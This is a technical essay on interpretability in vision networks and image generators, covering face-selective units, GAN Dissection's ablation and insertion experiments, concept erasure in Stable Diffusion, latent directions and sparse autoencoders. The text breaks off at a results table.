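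The same doubts apply to Network Dissection, an earlier method from Bau's group. It compares the area of an image where a unit is active with the area that people have marked as showing an object. A unit counts as a detector if the overlap between the two areas, divided by the total area they cover, exceeds 0.04. Gale and colleagues examined the highest-scoring "bus" units in three other recognition networks. For each unit, fewer than 75% of the 60 images that activated it most showed buses, and for one unit none did. Gale and colleagues also noted that researchers had reported impressively selective units in GANs, but that nobody had yet checked these units' hit rates and false alarms.

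### Face-selective units without training

Units can also respond to faces in an untrained network. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) gave random weights to AlexNet's convolutional layers, which produce its channels. They then showed the network greyscale images of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs, matched for brightness, contrast, size and position. They counted each position in each channel as a separate unit, which gave 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer. On average, about 250 of these responded significantly more to faces than to the other images.

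At the researchers' significance level of 0.001, at most about 43 units would be expected to pass by chance. The selected units also responded more to whole faces than to faces with rearranged parts, and more to faces from four other image sets than to non-faces. A simple classifier that used only face-selective units detected faces nearly as well as one that used the whole layer.

Baek and colleagues found that untrained networks also had units selective for 39 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, including a flower called the gazania. Such units were more common for categories whose images produced similar activations, and those images tended to have a simple, consistent layout. Front views of faces, for example, have dark patches in roughly the same places. With tens of thousands of random filters, some will match that layout by chance.

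Training the network on ImageNet made its face-selective units less selective on average. Adding a set of face images to the training data made the units more selective than those in the untrained network, but there were fewer of them. Training seems to have made the strongest units more selective and eliminated many weak ones.

Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, came to a different conclusion about untrained networks. They picked units that responded more to faces than to either objects or scenes in one set of images, then tested them on two other sets. The preference for faces didn't carry over in an untrained ResNet-50, a deeper network than AlexNet, but it did in eight ResNet-50s that other groups had trained on ImageNet without labels. Those eight had learned to give similar activations to altered versions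 of the same image, such as different crops. In the final layer tested, 3.6% of their units were face-selective.

The two studies used different networks, images and criteria, so they don't settle whether random networks have robust face units. In Le and colleagues' control, the best unit in the random network was only 2.2 percentage points more accurate than always answering "no face", which suggests that any face units in such networks are weak. A small difference in average response can be highly statistically significant but of little use for telling faces from other things.

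A unit's significant preference for faces is not enough to show that a network has learned to represent them. A unit in an untrained network can have such a preference, even though the network has learned nothing, including how to use that unit's response in later layers. To support that claim about a trained generator, researchers would need to show that its face units are clearly more selective than the most selective units in a copy with random weights.

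### Networks trained on objects

A trained network's response to faces could also be a by-product of learning about other things. In *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) froze all but the last layer of five recognition networks trained on ImageNet. They retrained that layer to tell faces from objects, using about 12,900 pictures of faces and 12,700 of objects. All five networks were then more than 97% accurate on other images from the same collections.

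Zhao and colleagues next tested the networks on 300 photographs of objects that look like faces, such as arrangements of food. The networks classified 13% to 20% of these as faces, compared with 5% to 7% of ordinary objects. Turning real faces upside down reduced accuracy by 5 to 8 percentage points, while turning objects upside down didn't reduce it. People also find upside-down faces unusually hard to recognise, and the researchers took the results as signs of genuine face processing.

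The test with upside-down images is weaker evidence than it appears, because the networks could only classify images as "face" or "object". Anything that made images look less like upright faces would therefore produce more errors on faces and fewer on objects. Accuracy on upside-down objects did rise slightly in most of the networks.

There is also some doubt about whether the networks had never learned from faces. Zhao and colleagues said that ImageNet's human faces were masked or blurred, but Baek and colleagues described the original collection as containing faces without a label for them. The researchers avoided this problem in the second experiment by training the same five designs on a smaller collection from which assistants had removed pictures of people and, in one version, animals too.

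When trained without images of people or animals, the networks still learned to separate faces from objects once their last layer was retrained. But they now misclassified 24% to 41% of ordinary objects as faces in the test. They classified face-like objects as faces only 2 to 11 percentage points more often than ordinary objects, and the difference was not statistically significant in two of the five networks.

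Since the last layer learned from thousands of labelled faces, it was in effect a linear probe. Its success shows that faces were easy to read from features learned for other purposes. Zhao and colleagues also reported that 10% to 20% of the units feeding into the last layer of the ImageNet networks were "face units", and said these had developed during the retraining. But the layers that compute those units' activations were frozen, so the units must have responded the same way before it. The criterion was also lenient, because about 5% of units would have passed it by chance.

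These results weaken the inference that a unit represents faces because it responds to them, but for a different reason than the results on untrained networks. These units had learned something useful, though not necessarily anything about faces. A unit that learned to detect two dark circles on a lighter background because this helped with cars and power sockets would also respond to eyes. Someone who tested it only on faces and a few other categories could easily call it a face unit.

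### Face cells and general features

Neuroscientists have had a similar argument about face cells, which are neurons that respond more to faces than to other things. Monkeys have patches of visual cortex containing many of these cells, which partly inspired Le and colleagues' experiment. It has been unclear whether face cells have a special code for faces or respond to general visual features that faces happen to have.

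If a cell's responses to objects without faces can be used to predict its responses to faces, general features may explain its preference for faces. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* reports that its researchers had previously predicted face selectivity this way. In the new study, they used the features of a recognition network to model each cell's responses to images with neither real nor illusory faces. The model captured the cells' preference for objects that people see as faces. The researchers thought that the cells were mostly responding to local features, such as the dark holes in a belt or the roundness of an egg yolk, and that these didn't have to be arranged like a face.

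Artificial face units also respond more to some non-face images than to others. In all eight trained networks that Janini and Cichy studied, the face-selective units responded more to round objects than to angular ones, and more to round textures, such as bubbles, than to metal gratings. A unit can still contribute to recognising faces even if its response reflects a more general feature. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle found that disabling the units selective for a category in networks trained without labels selectively impaired recognition.

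The newest evidence on face cells shows that the answer can depend on when one measures them. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, recorded from several hundred cells in the face patches of three macaques while the animals looked at more than a thousand faces and 1,392 other objects. They used AlexNet to describe each image by a list of 60 features, f, and modelled a cell's response as

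r = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + c₆₀f₆₀.

The weights c define the direction in feature space along which the cell's response increases. The researchers fitted the weights twice, once using only faces and once only other objects. If a cell used a single general code, the two directions should have matched.

Averaged over most of the response, the direction fitted to objects explained none of the variation in responses to faces, and the reverse was also true. But when Shi and colleagues looked at short intervals, they found that the two directions were similar until about 100 milliseconds after the image appeared, when the direction for faces changed abruptly. In one of the face patches, 62% of cells reversed their preferences along the two main dimensions of the feature space. The cells also began to respond to finer differences between faces, and the researchers could reconstruct individual faces more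 accurately from the later activity. They found no such switch when the monkeys looked at other objects.

A change in a cell's code was a better sign that the brain was treating an image as a face than the strength of the cell's response was. Pictures of animals' bodies with the heads hidden produced stronger average responses than some faces did, but didn't trigger the change. Some degraded pictures of faces triggered it even though they produced weak responses.

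Shi and colleagues think the cells first detect a face and then identify whose it is. Johannes Fahrenfort, a psychologist who was not involved in the work, told The Transmitter (*Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate*, 2026) that the switch might instead reflect a change in how the brain organises what it sees, or in conscious experience. On either interpretation, a cell's early preference for faces can come from a general code, and the evidence for something specific to faces is in its later response.

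AlexNet has no equivalent of this switch. It processes each image in a single pass, and each of its units has one fixed direction in the feature space. Shi and colleagues applied their method to these units and found, as they expected, that the directions fitted to faces and to objects were correlated.

### What a test in a generator would need

None of these studies measured selectivity for faces inside a modern image generator. The closest evidence is the person channel in Kadkhodaie and colleagues' denoiser, but they identified it from the images that activated it most, a method that can make a unit look more selective than it is. Judged by such images alone, the monarch unit in AlexNet would look like an almost perfect detector.

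A proper measurement would be fairly straightforward with any downloadable model that generates images both with and without faces, which rules out a StyleGAN trained only on portraits. An experimenter could generate a large, varied set of images, use existing software to label those that contain faces, and calculate hit and false-alarm rates for every unit in the model and in an untrained copy. They could then check whether a unit's responses to images without faces predict its responses to faces.

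In a diffusion model, the experimenter would also have to measure each unit separately at different time steps, because the same unit might mark where a face will go at an early step and respond to skin texture at a later one. Averaging over all the steps could hide this change, just as averaging over time hid the switch in the macaques' face cells.

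## Units that make objects appear and disappear

A unit's hits and false alarms show how reliably it accompanies faces, but not whether it helps to draw them. Two units, A and B, might always be active together wherever a face will appear, while later layers use only A to draw it. The two would look equally selective no matter how many images a researcher tested. Turning each one off separately would reveal the difference, because the face would disappear without A and nothing would change without B.

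A unit in a recognition network responds to an existing image, but Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* that a generator's units activate before the image exists. A unit that is active wherever a lampshade will appear must therefore either help to draw the lampshade or be a by-product of the process that draws it, since there is no lampshade yet to detect.

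Even in recognition networks, units selective for one class are not always important. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites an earlier finding that removing such units reduced overall accuracy no more than removing other units. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, also found that these units were not critical to how well a network generalised.

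But turning off a few units can greatly reduce accuracy on one category while barely changing overall accuracy. Bau and colleagues (2020) studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They turned off the 20 units, out of 512 in its last convolutional layer, that mattered most for recognising ski resorts. Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 53.5%, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy across all 365 kinds fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. When they instead kept those 20 units and turned off the other 492, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%. The four most important units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees.

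### Matching units to objects

*GAN Dissection* applied this approach to image generators. Bau and colleagues studied versions of Progressive GAN, each trained without labels on one kind of scene. They looked for units whose activity matched an object's position in the generated image, then changed those units' activations to see whether the object appeared or disappeared.

A unit's activations form a coarse grid over the picture. To compare this grid with an object, a program enlarges it to the size of the image and marks every pixel where the activation exceeds a threshold. A segmentation network, which is a recognition network trained to label each pixel with what it shows, separately marks the pixels that belong to, say, a tree. The program then calculates intersection over union (IoU), the measure of overlap that Network Dissection also uses:

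IoU = (pixels in both areas) / (pixels in either area).

If the unit is active on 200 pixels, the tree covers 300 and they overlap on 150, then 200 + 300 − 150 = 350 pixels are in at least one of the two areas. The IoU is 150/350, or about 0.43, on a scale where a perfect match scores 1.

Bau and colleagues calculated this over many generated images at once. For unit u and category c, the formula is

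IoU(u, c) = E|(rᵤ > t) ∧ s_c(x)| / E|(rᵤ > t) ∨ s_c(x)|.

Here rᵤ is the unit's enlarged grid, t is the threshold and s_c(x) marks the pixels of image x that show category c. The symbols ∧ and ∨ mean "and" and "or", vertical bars denote the number of pixels, and E is the average over images. The researchers used a separate set of images to choose, for each pair of unit and category, the t that maximised I/H. I is the mutual information between two sets of pixels, those where the unit's grid exceeds t and those that show the category, and H is their joint entropy, the total information in both.

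The best-known match was between tables and a unit in the dining-room generator, with an IoU of 0.34. A unit in the living-room generator matched sofas with an IoU of 0.29. In the table unit's layer, 31 of the 512 units matched tables or parts of tables, and in the sofa unit's layer, 65 of 512 matched sofas.

Most of the units that matched objects were in the middle of the network. In a living-room generator with 14 convolutional layers, the first layer had almost none, though two units favoured the ceiling. Layers 4 to 7 had many units that matched objects and their parts, while units from layer 10 onwards mostly matched materials, edges and colours. Some units matched only part of an object. The conference-room generator, for example, had separate units for a person's head and body.

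The number of matching units and their average IoU also grew during training. This is some evidence that the units reflect what the network learned, unlike the weakly face-selective units in untrained networks. It isn't conclusive, because the segmentation network would also find fewer recognisable objects in the poor images a generator makes early in training.

### How good the matches are

Bau and colleagues set a low standard for a match, counting a unit as matching a category if its IoU exceeded 0.05 and it agreed with the segmentation on more than 75% of pixels. If a unit and an object cover equal areas, an IoU of 0.05 means that less than a tenth of the unit's area falls on the object. A unit could even pass by chance. Suppose a unit is active on 10% of pixels and an unrelated category also covers 10%. They will share about 1% of the pixels and together cover 19%, which gives an IoU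 of 0.053. They will also agree on 82% of pixels, mostly where neither is present. A count of matching units therefore means little without their IoU scores. The table unit matched much better. Its IoU of 0.34 means that, with equal areas, about half of the unit's area is on tables.

A low IoU can also understate how well a unit matches a category. Layer 4 has only an 8 × 8 grid for a 256 × 256-pixel image, so its units can't trace an object's outline. The 2020 paper used a fixed threshold that marked only the top 1% of each unit's activations, so if sofas covered a quarter of all pixels, a unit active only on sofas could have an IoU of no more than 4%. One unit in the scene-recognition network had an IoU of 9% for aeroplanes, but Bau and colleagues could use it to tell aeroplanes from other objects in ImageNet with 85.6% accuracy, averaged over the two groups. The segmentation network's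 average IoU with human labels was only 23.4% for objects, so its errors probably caused some of the disagreement between units and segmentations.

IoU itself is a reasonable measure. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 ways of scoring how well a description fits a unit. A good measure should give a lower score when the description is too narrow or too broad, and only five of the 18, including IoU, passed both tests. In one example with six pictures, a unit is active for two dogs and a cat but not for a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. The IoU is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal". Precision is 1 for both "pet" and "animal", so it doesn't penalize the broader description. These results support using IoU to choose between descriptions, but they don't justify any particular cut-off. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts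 of Influence* (2025) still used a cut-off of 0.04.

A different objection is that the segmentation network supplies the human categories in advance. It recognised 336 kinds of object, along with some parts and materials. The method labelled each unit with whichever of these fitted best, so it could not have found a category missing from the list. Bau and colleagues checked the labels for one layer of a living-room generator by asking crowd workers to describe, in a word or two, the image regions where each unit was most active. For 201 of the 512 units, at least half the descriptions used the same word. The automatic method labelled 154 of those units, and most workers rated 149 of these labels as accurate.

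The labels were usually sensible for units where people also saw a clear pattern, but people saw no clear pattern for 311 units. The check also found a unit that was active for the white bars at the top and bottom of some pictures, which the segmentation network had no label for. Workers who saw the 20 images that most activated another unit called it a sofa unit, but across 1,000 images it matched ceilings better.

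The generator never received any labels, so the list of categories affected only the measurement. If the generator's units had been unrelated to human categories, a segmentation network could not have made one of them match tables so closely. Even a good match doesn't show exactly where a unit's category ends, including whether the tree units represent exactly the category "tree".

### Ablation, insertion and the average causal effect

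To test whether matching units cause objects to appear, Bau and colleagues divided a layer's activations into two parts. One part, r_U,P, contains the activations of a chosen group of units U at chosen places P. The other, r_rest, contains everything else. If f stands for the later layers of the generator, the three images to compare are

original: x = f(r_U,P, r_rest)

ablated: xₐ = f(0, r_rest)

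inserted: xᵢ = f(k, r_rest).

Ablation sets the chosen activations to zero. Insertion sets them to k, which holds each unit's average activation at places where the category appears. If the units cause trees, trees should disappear from xₐ and appear in xᵢ. The average causal effect of the units U on category c is the difference between the two:

δ(U→c) = E[s_c(xᵢ)] − E[s_c(xₐ)],

averaged over random inputs and places. The researchers divided this by how common the category normally is, so that they could compare rare and common objects. For example, if doors normally cover 2% of the tested area, 6% after insertion and 1% after ablation, the effect is (0.06 − 0.01)/0.02 = 2.5.

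They found that objects usually depended on several units, so they had to search for a group. A layer of 512 units has more than 10³⁵ possible groups of 20, far too many to test. They instead gave each unit a number αᵤ between 0 and 1 for how strongly to intervene on it. A partial ablation replaces r by (1 − α)r, and a partial insertion replaces it by αk + (1 − α)r. An automatic procedure then adjusted all the αs together to minimise

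−δ(α→c) + λ‖α‖₂.

The first term rewards a large causal effect, the second penalizes intervening on more units than necessary, and λ sets the balance between them. The search started from the units' IoU scores. The researchers then kept the 20 units with the highest α for each category, using a fixed number to make comparisons fair.

This search resembles training a probe, except that it aims to control the output rather than predict it. It adjusts 512 numbers, using the segmentation network's classifications as labels. Finding some combination of units that controls trees is therefore not very surprising, especially since setting all 512 units at one place to k tends to produce the category strongly. The more informative results are that a small group of units is enough and that the same group works on new images.

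Units that affect an object can also be found without the causal search. In the 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues took the 20 units with the highest IoU for trees in a church generator. Turning them off removed 53.3% of the tree pixels across 10,000 random images. Choosing units by the causal search had produced a larger effect in the earlier study, but units chosen only for where they were active still had a substantial effect.

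### Removing people, trees and tables

The result closest to faces comes from the conference-room generator, where turning off 20 units removed most of the people from the pictures. Turning off other groups of 20 removed most of the curtains and windows. But turning off the units for tables and chairs only made these objects smaller and sparser. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) write in *On the Units of GANs* that "not every object has a simple causal encoding".

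Windows were harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms. The researchers hypothesized that an object is easier to remove if the generator has learned to draw the room both with and without it. Conference rooms nearly always have chairs and bedrooms nearly always have windows, so the generator never had to learn to draw these rooms without them. Another possibility is that tables and chairs depend on more than 20 units. Turning off larger groups of units would help distinguish between the two explanations.

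If the hypothesis is right, a network trained only on portraits might have no small group of units that could remove a face. People in conference rooms are a better test because a conference room can appear without them. However, the segmentation network counted pixels showing people, not faces, and the conference-room generator had separate units for heads and bodies. The experiment therefore shows that a small group of units controls whether people appear, but not that any of those units represents a face.

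General damage to the network can't easily explain these effects. In a separate experiment, Bau and colleagues turned off 20 units that they had linked to visible flaws in the images. This improved the images' score on a standard measure of realism, where lower is better, from 43.16 to 27.14. Turning off 20 random units left the score at 43.17. The generator can therefore lose 20 random units with little effect on overall image quality.

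Removing trees from the church pictures was also quite selective, leaving the images realistic and the buildings unchanged. Where a tree had stood in front of a building, the altered image showed walls and windows. Bau and colleagues took this as a sign that the generator had computed details of the building that the tree would have hidden. The later layers might instead have filled the gap with whatever suited the surroundings once the tree activations were gone. One could test between these explanations by checking whether a probe on the same layer can detect the hidden windows before the tree units are turned off.

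Nearly half of the tree pixels survived the ablation, so those 20 units were not the only source of trees. Single units were even less reliable. One unit in a kitchen generator predicted whether an image would contain a large window with 78.2% accuracy, but the network sometimes generated large windows while the unit was inactive, so other units must have been able to produce them. Units could still play a causal role as a group, but these experiments never isolated a single component responsible for an object. The 20 tree units might consist of separate units for trunks, leaves and branches.

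### Doors in buildings and in the sky

Bau and colleagues also tried inserting doors into images from the church generator. They chose 20 units that controlled doors and, at a single location in layer 4, set them to their usual level for doors. This often produced a door when the location was on a building. Each door's size, material, style and orientation suited its building, even though the units received the same values every time. Insertion worked particularly well where there was already a window, and it sometimes made an existing door larger.

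This makes it unlikely that the units store a picture of one door. They seem to provide something closer to an instruction, which later layers carry out differently in different places, as one would expect if the units represented doors in general. This is only modest evidence of abstraction, though, because the variety might come entirely from the later layers, which get information about the building from the other 492 units.

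The same intervention produced no door in the sky or on a tree. The researchers described this as a veto by later layers. They measured how much the intervention changed each of those layers. On average, the change grew until layer 12. By layer 14, it was larger when they had intervened near a building than near trees or sky. The intervention therefore affected the later layers everywhere but influenced the final picture less where a door would make no sense. The researchers did not know how the network suppressed the effect.

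There are at least three explanations for the missing door. The units might represent a door, with later layers combining that signal with facts about the scene, such as that doors need walls. The generator would then represent a relationship between two kinds of object, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it handles only patterns of pixels. Or the units might represent something less than a door, such as an opening in a wall, that has no visible effect where there is no wall. The success of the intervention on windows fits both of these explanations. Finally, the generator might never have produced that combination of door and sky activations in training, in which case the missing door might not be evidence of what it learned.

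On any of these explanations, the door units fail the strict condition for explicit representation in *GAN Dissection*, because the results in the sky show that drawing a door also depends heavily on other activations. That condition may be too strict, since a useful representation of doors should interact with information about buildings. A more realistic condition would require the units to control doors wherever a door is possible, and there is much better evidence that they meet it.

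### Activations outside the normal range

The worry about unfamiliar combinations applies to most interventions. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate it in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* with two units whose normal activations all lie within a circle of radius R centred on the origin. Two of these normal states are (R, 0) and (0, R). Taking the first unit's value from the first state and the second unit's value from the second gives (R, R), which is R√2 from the centre and so outside the circle, even though each value is normal on its own. The same happens for almost any shape of normal range. The researchers also measured three widely used kinds of intervention, and all three produced activations outside the normal range.

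An abnormal change to a layer's activations is sometimes harmless. If h is the layer's list of activations, v the abnormal part of the change and W the next layer's weights, then W(h + v) = Wh whenever Wv = 0, so the next layer's result is the same. But the change can also activate a pathway the network doesn't normally use. The output could then support the researcher's hypothesis even though the network normally produces that output in another way. Grant and colleagues stress that abnormal activations don't by themselves make a conclusion wrong, and that whether they matter depends on the claim being tested.

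The door experiment carries this risk because the other units at that place still held values for brick or sky, even though each inserted value was the unit's average for doors and well within its normal range. The successful insertions are still fairly convincing. An accidental pathway would be unlikely to produce well-formed doors that match the buildings around them, and enlarging an existing door probably requires a less unusual state than creating a new one. Removing trees by setting units to zero, rather than to high values, also left realistic pictures. The failed insertions in the sky are weaker evidence, because an unusual state could easily produce no visible effect.

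### Stimulating a face unit

Kim, Daniali and colleagues (2020) used a much more extreme intervention in an experiment on faces, reported in *The Selectivity and Competition of the Mind's Eye in Visual Perception*. They wanted to reproduce the experience of a 26-year-old epilepsy patient who had electrodes on the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds strongly to faces. When researchers stimulated this region, the patient saw parts of faces on ordinary objects. Looking at a box, the patient reported "an eye, an eye, and a mouth".

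Kim and colleagues built a network that reconstructs images using two pathways of three layers each. They trained one pathway on 10,000 photographs of faces and the other on 10,000 general photographs from ImageNet. The two pathways then reconstructed each new image together, with all their units competing to account for it. While the network reconstructed a picture of an object, the researchers drove a randomly chosen unit in the top layer of the face pathway at 2,000 times its normal strength. The other units partly compensated, but parts of a face still appeared on top of the object.

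The unit clearly had a causal effect on the image. But the experiment says little about whether networks develop a representation of faces, because the researchers had trained that whole pathway on nothing else. Almost any unit in its top layer could be expected to add something face-like. The design also limits how abstract the unit can be. The network builds its reconstruction as a sum,

x̂ = a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + a₃φ₃ + …,

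where each a is a unit's activation and each φ is a fixed pattern of pixels. Driving one unit harder adds more of the same pattern, whatever the object is. This is quite different from the door units, whose effect varied with the building. When Kim and colleagues trained the face pathway only on white men, it used white male faces to reconstruct everyone else, and the lower layers had to correct the details.

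In the same network, selectivity depended on competition between the two pathways. When they worked separately, neither responded much more to its own kind of image than to the other. Once they competed, the top layer of the face pathway responded to faces about twice as strongly as the top layer of the object pathway did, and the ratio of the two responses separated faces from objects with over 99% accuracy. Competition did not change the patterns that the units could draw. A researcher who measured the face pathway alone could have missed its specialisation, but might have found it by stimulating the pathway's units.

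### Attempts in diffusion models

Similar experiments on Stable Diffusion have had mixed results. In *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026) searched for units responsible for particular concepts in the cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5, through which the prompt influences the denoiser. They looked for units that strongly affected how well the image matched the prompt. Turning off the 23 units they found for "Van Gogh" removed the painter's style, but it also damaged unrelated pictures, such as one of a realistic man. Turning off all 14 units for "dog" didn't stop the model from drawing dogs.

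The researchers concluded that the information about dogs was spread across the whole network. That is plausible, but the experiment was a harder test than the one on GANs. Everything a Progressive GAN draws must pass through the layer where Bau and colleagues intervened, whereas Stable Diffusion has skip connections and receives the prompt at many layers. The 14 units may have helped draw dogs without being necessary. Mansi and colleagues also illustrated these results with example images, which are weaker evidence than pixel counts over thousands of images.

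Using an unconditional model would at least rule out the prompt as another way for the object to get into the image. An obvious channel to test is the one for people in the denoiser that Kadkhodaie and colleagues studied. They found that the channels in its layer fell roughly into two groups, those that respond to most images and those that respond to only a few, and the person channel is in the second group. Their experiment fixed the averages of all 512 channels at once, so it can't show what the person channel contributes. Turning that channel off throughout denoising and counting the people in the generated images would be a direct test, although the skip connections could still hide an effect.

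The damage to unrelated pictures that Mansi and colleagues saw may be a more general problem. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) identified the units in Stable Diffusion 1.4 that responded to each of 40 concepts. It measured the overlap between two groups of units by dividing the number they shared by the number in at least one of them. The overlap was as high as 0.71 for some pairs of concepts from different categories. Two groups of equal size with that score share about 83% of their units, so turning off one concept's units would probably affect the other. If individual units serve several concepts, they may be the wrong components to test. Some researchers therefore intervene on sparse features instead, and Tinaz and colleagues found sparse features that covered a person's face, hat or suit.

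## Directions and sparse features

A network can tell categories apart even if each unit responds to several of them, because later layers compute weighted sums of units. Suppose a layer with two units has activations (0.6, 0.8) for a face and (−0.8, 0.6) for a tree. The second unit hardly distinguishes them, since its activation is 0.8 for the face and 0.6 for the tree. But the weighted sum 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ equals 1 for the face and 0 for the tree. The direction (0.6, 0.8) therefore represents the category "face", although no single unit is dedicated to it.

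In some layers, the choice of units is arbitrary. If later layers use the activations h only through their weights W, then for any rotation R

Wh = (WR⁻¹)(Rh).

If a layer's activations h were replaced by Rh, where R is an invertible matrix, and the next weights W by WR⁻¹, the network would draw exactly the same images, but its units could be much more or much less selective. This equivalence fails where the network applies a further step to each unit separately, such as setting negative values to zero. Training may then favour units that correspond to useful categories, which could be one reason Bau and colleagues found so many units that matched objects.

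### More directions than units

A layer with n units can have at most n directions at right angles to one another. These directions don't interfere, so a later layer can read one without picking up the others. A network can use more than n directions if they interfere a little, an arrangement researchers call superposition.

Two units can hold three directions, for example:

face = (1, 0), tree = (−0.5, 0.87), car = (−0.5, −0.87).

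A later layer reads a direction by multiplying each activation by the direction's matching entry and adding the results (the dot product). If only a tree is present, the readings are −0.5 for face, 1 for tree and −0.5 for car, and setting negative values to zero leaves only the tree. If a face and a tree are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the face and tree readings are both 0.5. If all three are present, the activations cancel to zero. Superposition therefore works well only when few of the categories occur together. It also makes units hard to interpret. Here, the first unit's activation rises for faces and falls for both trees and cars.

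Larger layers have much more room. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, cite a mathematical result that d units can hold at least

e^(dε²/8)

directions of length 1, with no two having a dot product above ε. For the 1,280 units in several layers of Stable Diffusion and an ε of 0.3, this comes to about 1.8 million directions. The result shows that there is room for superposition, but not that any particular network uses it.

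### Directions in face generators

Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, gave the best-known early demonstration of directions in a face generator. They averaged the random inputs that had produced three pictures of smiling women, subtracted the average for women with neutral expressions and added the average for men with neutral expressions. The GAN generated pictures of smiling men from the result. The same arithmetic put glasses on women. They averaged three inputs for each kind of picture because using only one was unreliable. They judged the results by eye and did not measure how often the method worked.

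Shen, Gu and colleagues (2020) measured such directions in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, which introduced the InterFaceGAN method. They generated many faces and used a recognition network to score each for smile, age, glasses, gender and pose. For each attribute, they then fitted a flat boundary between the random inputs that produced the highest-scoring faces and those that produced the lowest-scoring ones. Every boundary was more than 95% accurate on held-out examples from these two extremes, and more than 75% accurate on the full set, which included the ambiguous faces in between.

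The boundary also gave them a way to edit a face. If n is the direction at right angles to the boundary and z is the random input, then

z′ = z + αn

moves the face towards a smile or away from one, depending on the sign of α. Some edits had side effects. Making a face older could also add glasses, probably because the older people in the training photographs wore them more often. The researchers reduced this by removing from the age direction n₁ the part that lay along the glasses direction n₂, which leaves n₁ − (n₁·n₂)n₂.

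These directions are in the generator's input, which is random and can't represent anything by itself. They show that the network turns a straight-line change in its input into a recognisable change in the face.

Kwon, Jeong and Uh found directions inside a diffusion model, and described them in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space* (2022). They learned a shift Δh to add to the denoiser's bottleneck. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, write the resulting denoising step as

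xₜ₋₁ = √αₜ₋₁ · Pₜ(with the shift) + Dₜ(without it),

where xₜ is the noisy image, αₜ₋₁ is a fixed number for that step, Pₜ is the denoiser's current estimate of the clean image and Dₜ points back towards the noisy one. Only the estimate of the clean image receives the shift.

When He and colleagues tested this method, a stronger shift towards smiling made people smile more, but also changed their identity, hairstyle and gender. They used a face-recognition network to score how closely each face still matched the original. The average score was 0.24 after the smile edit, compared with 0.94 when they passed the same photographs through the model without editing them. They tested only 32 images and had developed a competing method, but their results suggest that a direction can control one attribute while also changing others.

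All of these generators drew nothing but faces, so the directions only describe how one face differs from another.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Someone looking for a smile direction has to choose the attribute first. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large set of directions from the activations alone, and researchers work out afterwards what each one responds to. It approximates a layer's activations h as

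h ≈ s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + sₘfₘ + b,

where the f's are the sparse features, b is a fixed offset and the s's give the strength of each feature. There are usually several times more features than units, but nearly all of the strengths are zero for any one input.

An encoder calculates the strengths and a decoder rebuilds the activations:

s = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(h − b) + c)), h′ = W_dec s + b.

W_enc and W_dec are learned weights, and c is another learned offset. TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the others to zero, and ReLU then sets any remaining negative numbers to zero. The columns of W_dec are the features. Training minimises the squared difference between h and h′, with an extra term to reactivate features that have become inactive. It uses no labels and leaves the image generator unchanged.

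The three directions from the earlier example can serve as the features. The encoder then computes their dot products with h, and we set the offsets to zero and k to 1. For activations of (0.9, 0.1), the scores are 0.9 for face, −0.36 for tree and −0.54 for car. TopK keeps only the face score, so the decoder returns 0.9 × (1, 0) = (0.9, 0). The squared error is 0.01, about 1% of the squared length of the original activations.

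Real reconstructions are much less accurate. Tinaz and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with 5,120 features on layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that have 1,280 units. These accounted for between 36% and 78% of the variation in activations, depending on the layer, the time step, the number of active features and whether the denoiser had received a prompt. If a search of these features found none for faces, the face direction might be in the part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to capture.

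Interventions can largely avoid this problem. Tinaz and colleagues didn't replace a layer's activations with the imperfect reconstruction, but added or subtracted a feature's direction from the original activations:

h_new = h + βf.

Whatever the sparse autoencoder missed therefore stays in place. Surkov and colleagues did the same.

### Layout first, style later

Tinaz and colleagues trained separate sparse autoencoders for the first, middle and last of the 50 denoising steps. To name the features, they generated images from 40,000 prompts and used recognition networks to outline and label the objects. A feature received an object's name if the area where the feature was active and the area of the object had an IoU above 0.5, a stricter threshold than the 0.05 in *GAN Dissection*.

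They then used the named features to predict the layout of 5,000 new images. At each location, they compared the names of the most active features with each noun in the prompt, using an older language tool that measures how similarly two words are used. At the first step, bottleneck features predicted where the objects would be with an average IoU of about 0.26. If the predicted and actual areas are equal in size, this means that about 41% of the predicted area falls on the object. The denoiser's own estimate of the finished image contained no visible trace of the scene at that step. By the middle step, the predictions were almost as accurate as they would become.

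The main objects in photographs are often near the centre, so an IoU of 0.26 is hard to judge without knowing how well a fixed guess would do. The interventions are better evidence. For ten kinds of object, including dogs, books and doors, the researchers tried to confine the object to one quarter of the picture by strengthening its features there and weakening them everywhere else. In a second experiment, they added a feature for cartoons, paintings or beach scenes across the whole picture. They counted this as a success if the image became more similar to the target according to CLIP, the network that matches captions with pictures.

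| Stage of denoising | Object in the chosen quarter | Style edit counted as a success | Visible change after style edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.65 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.39 |
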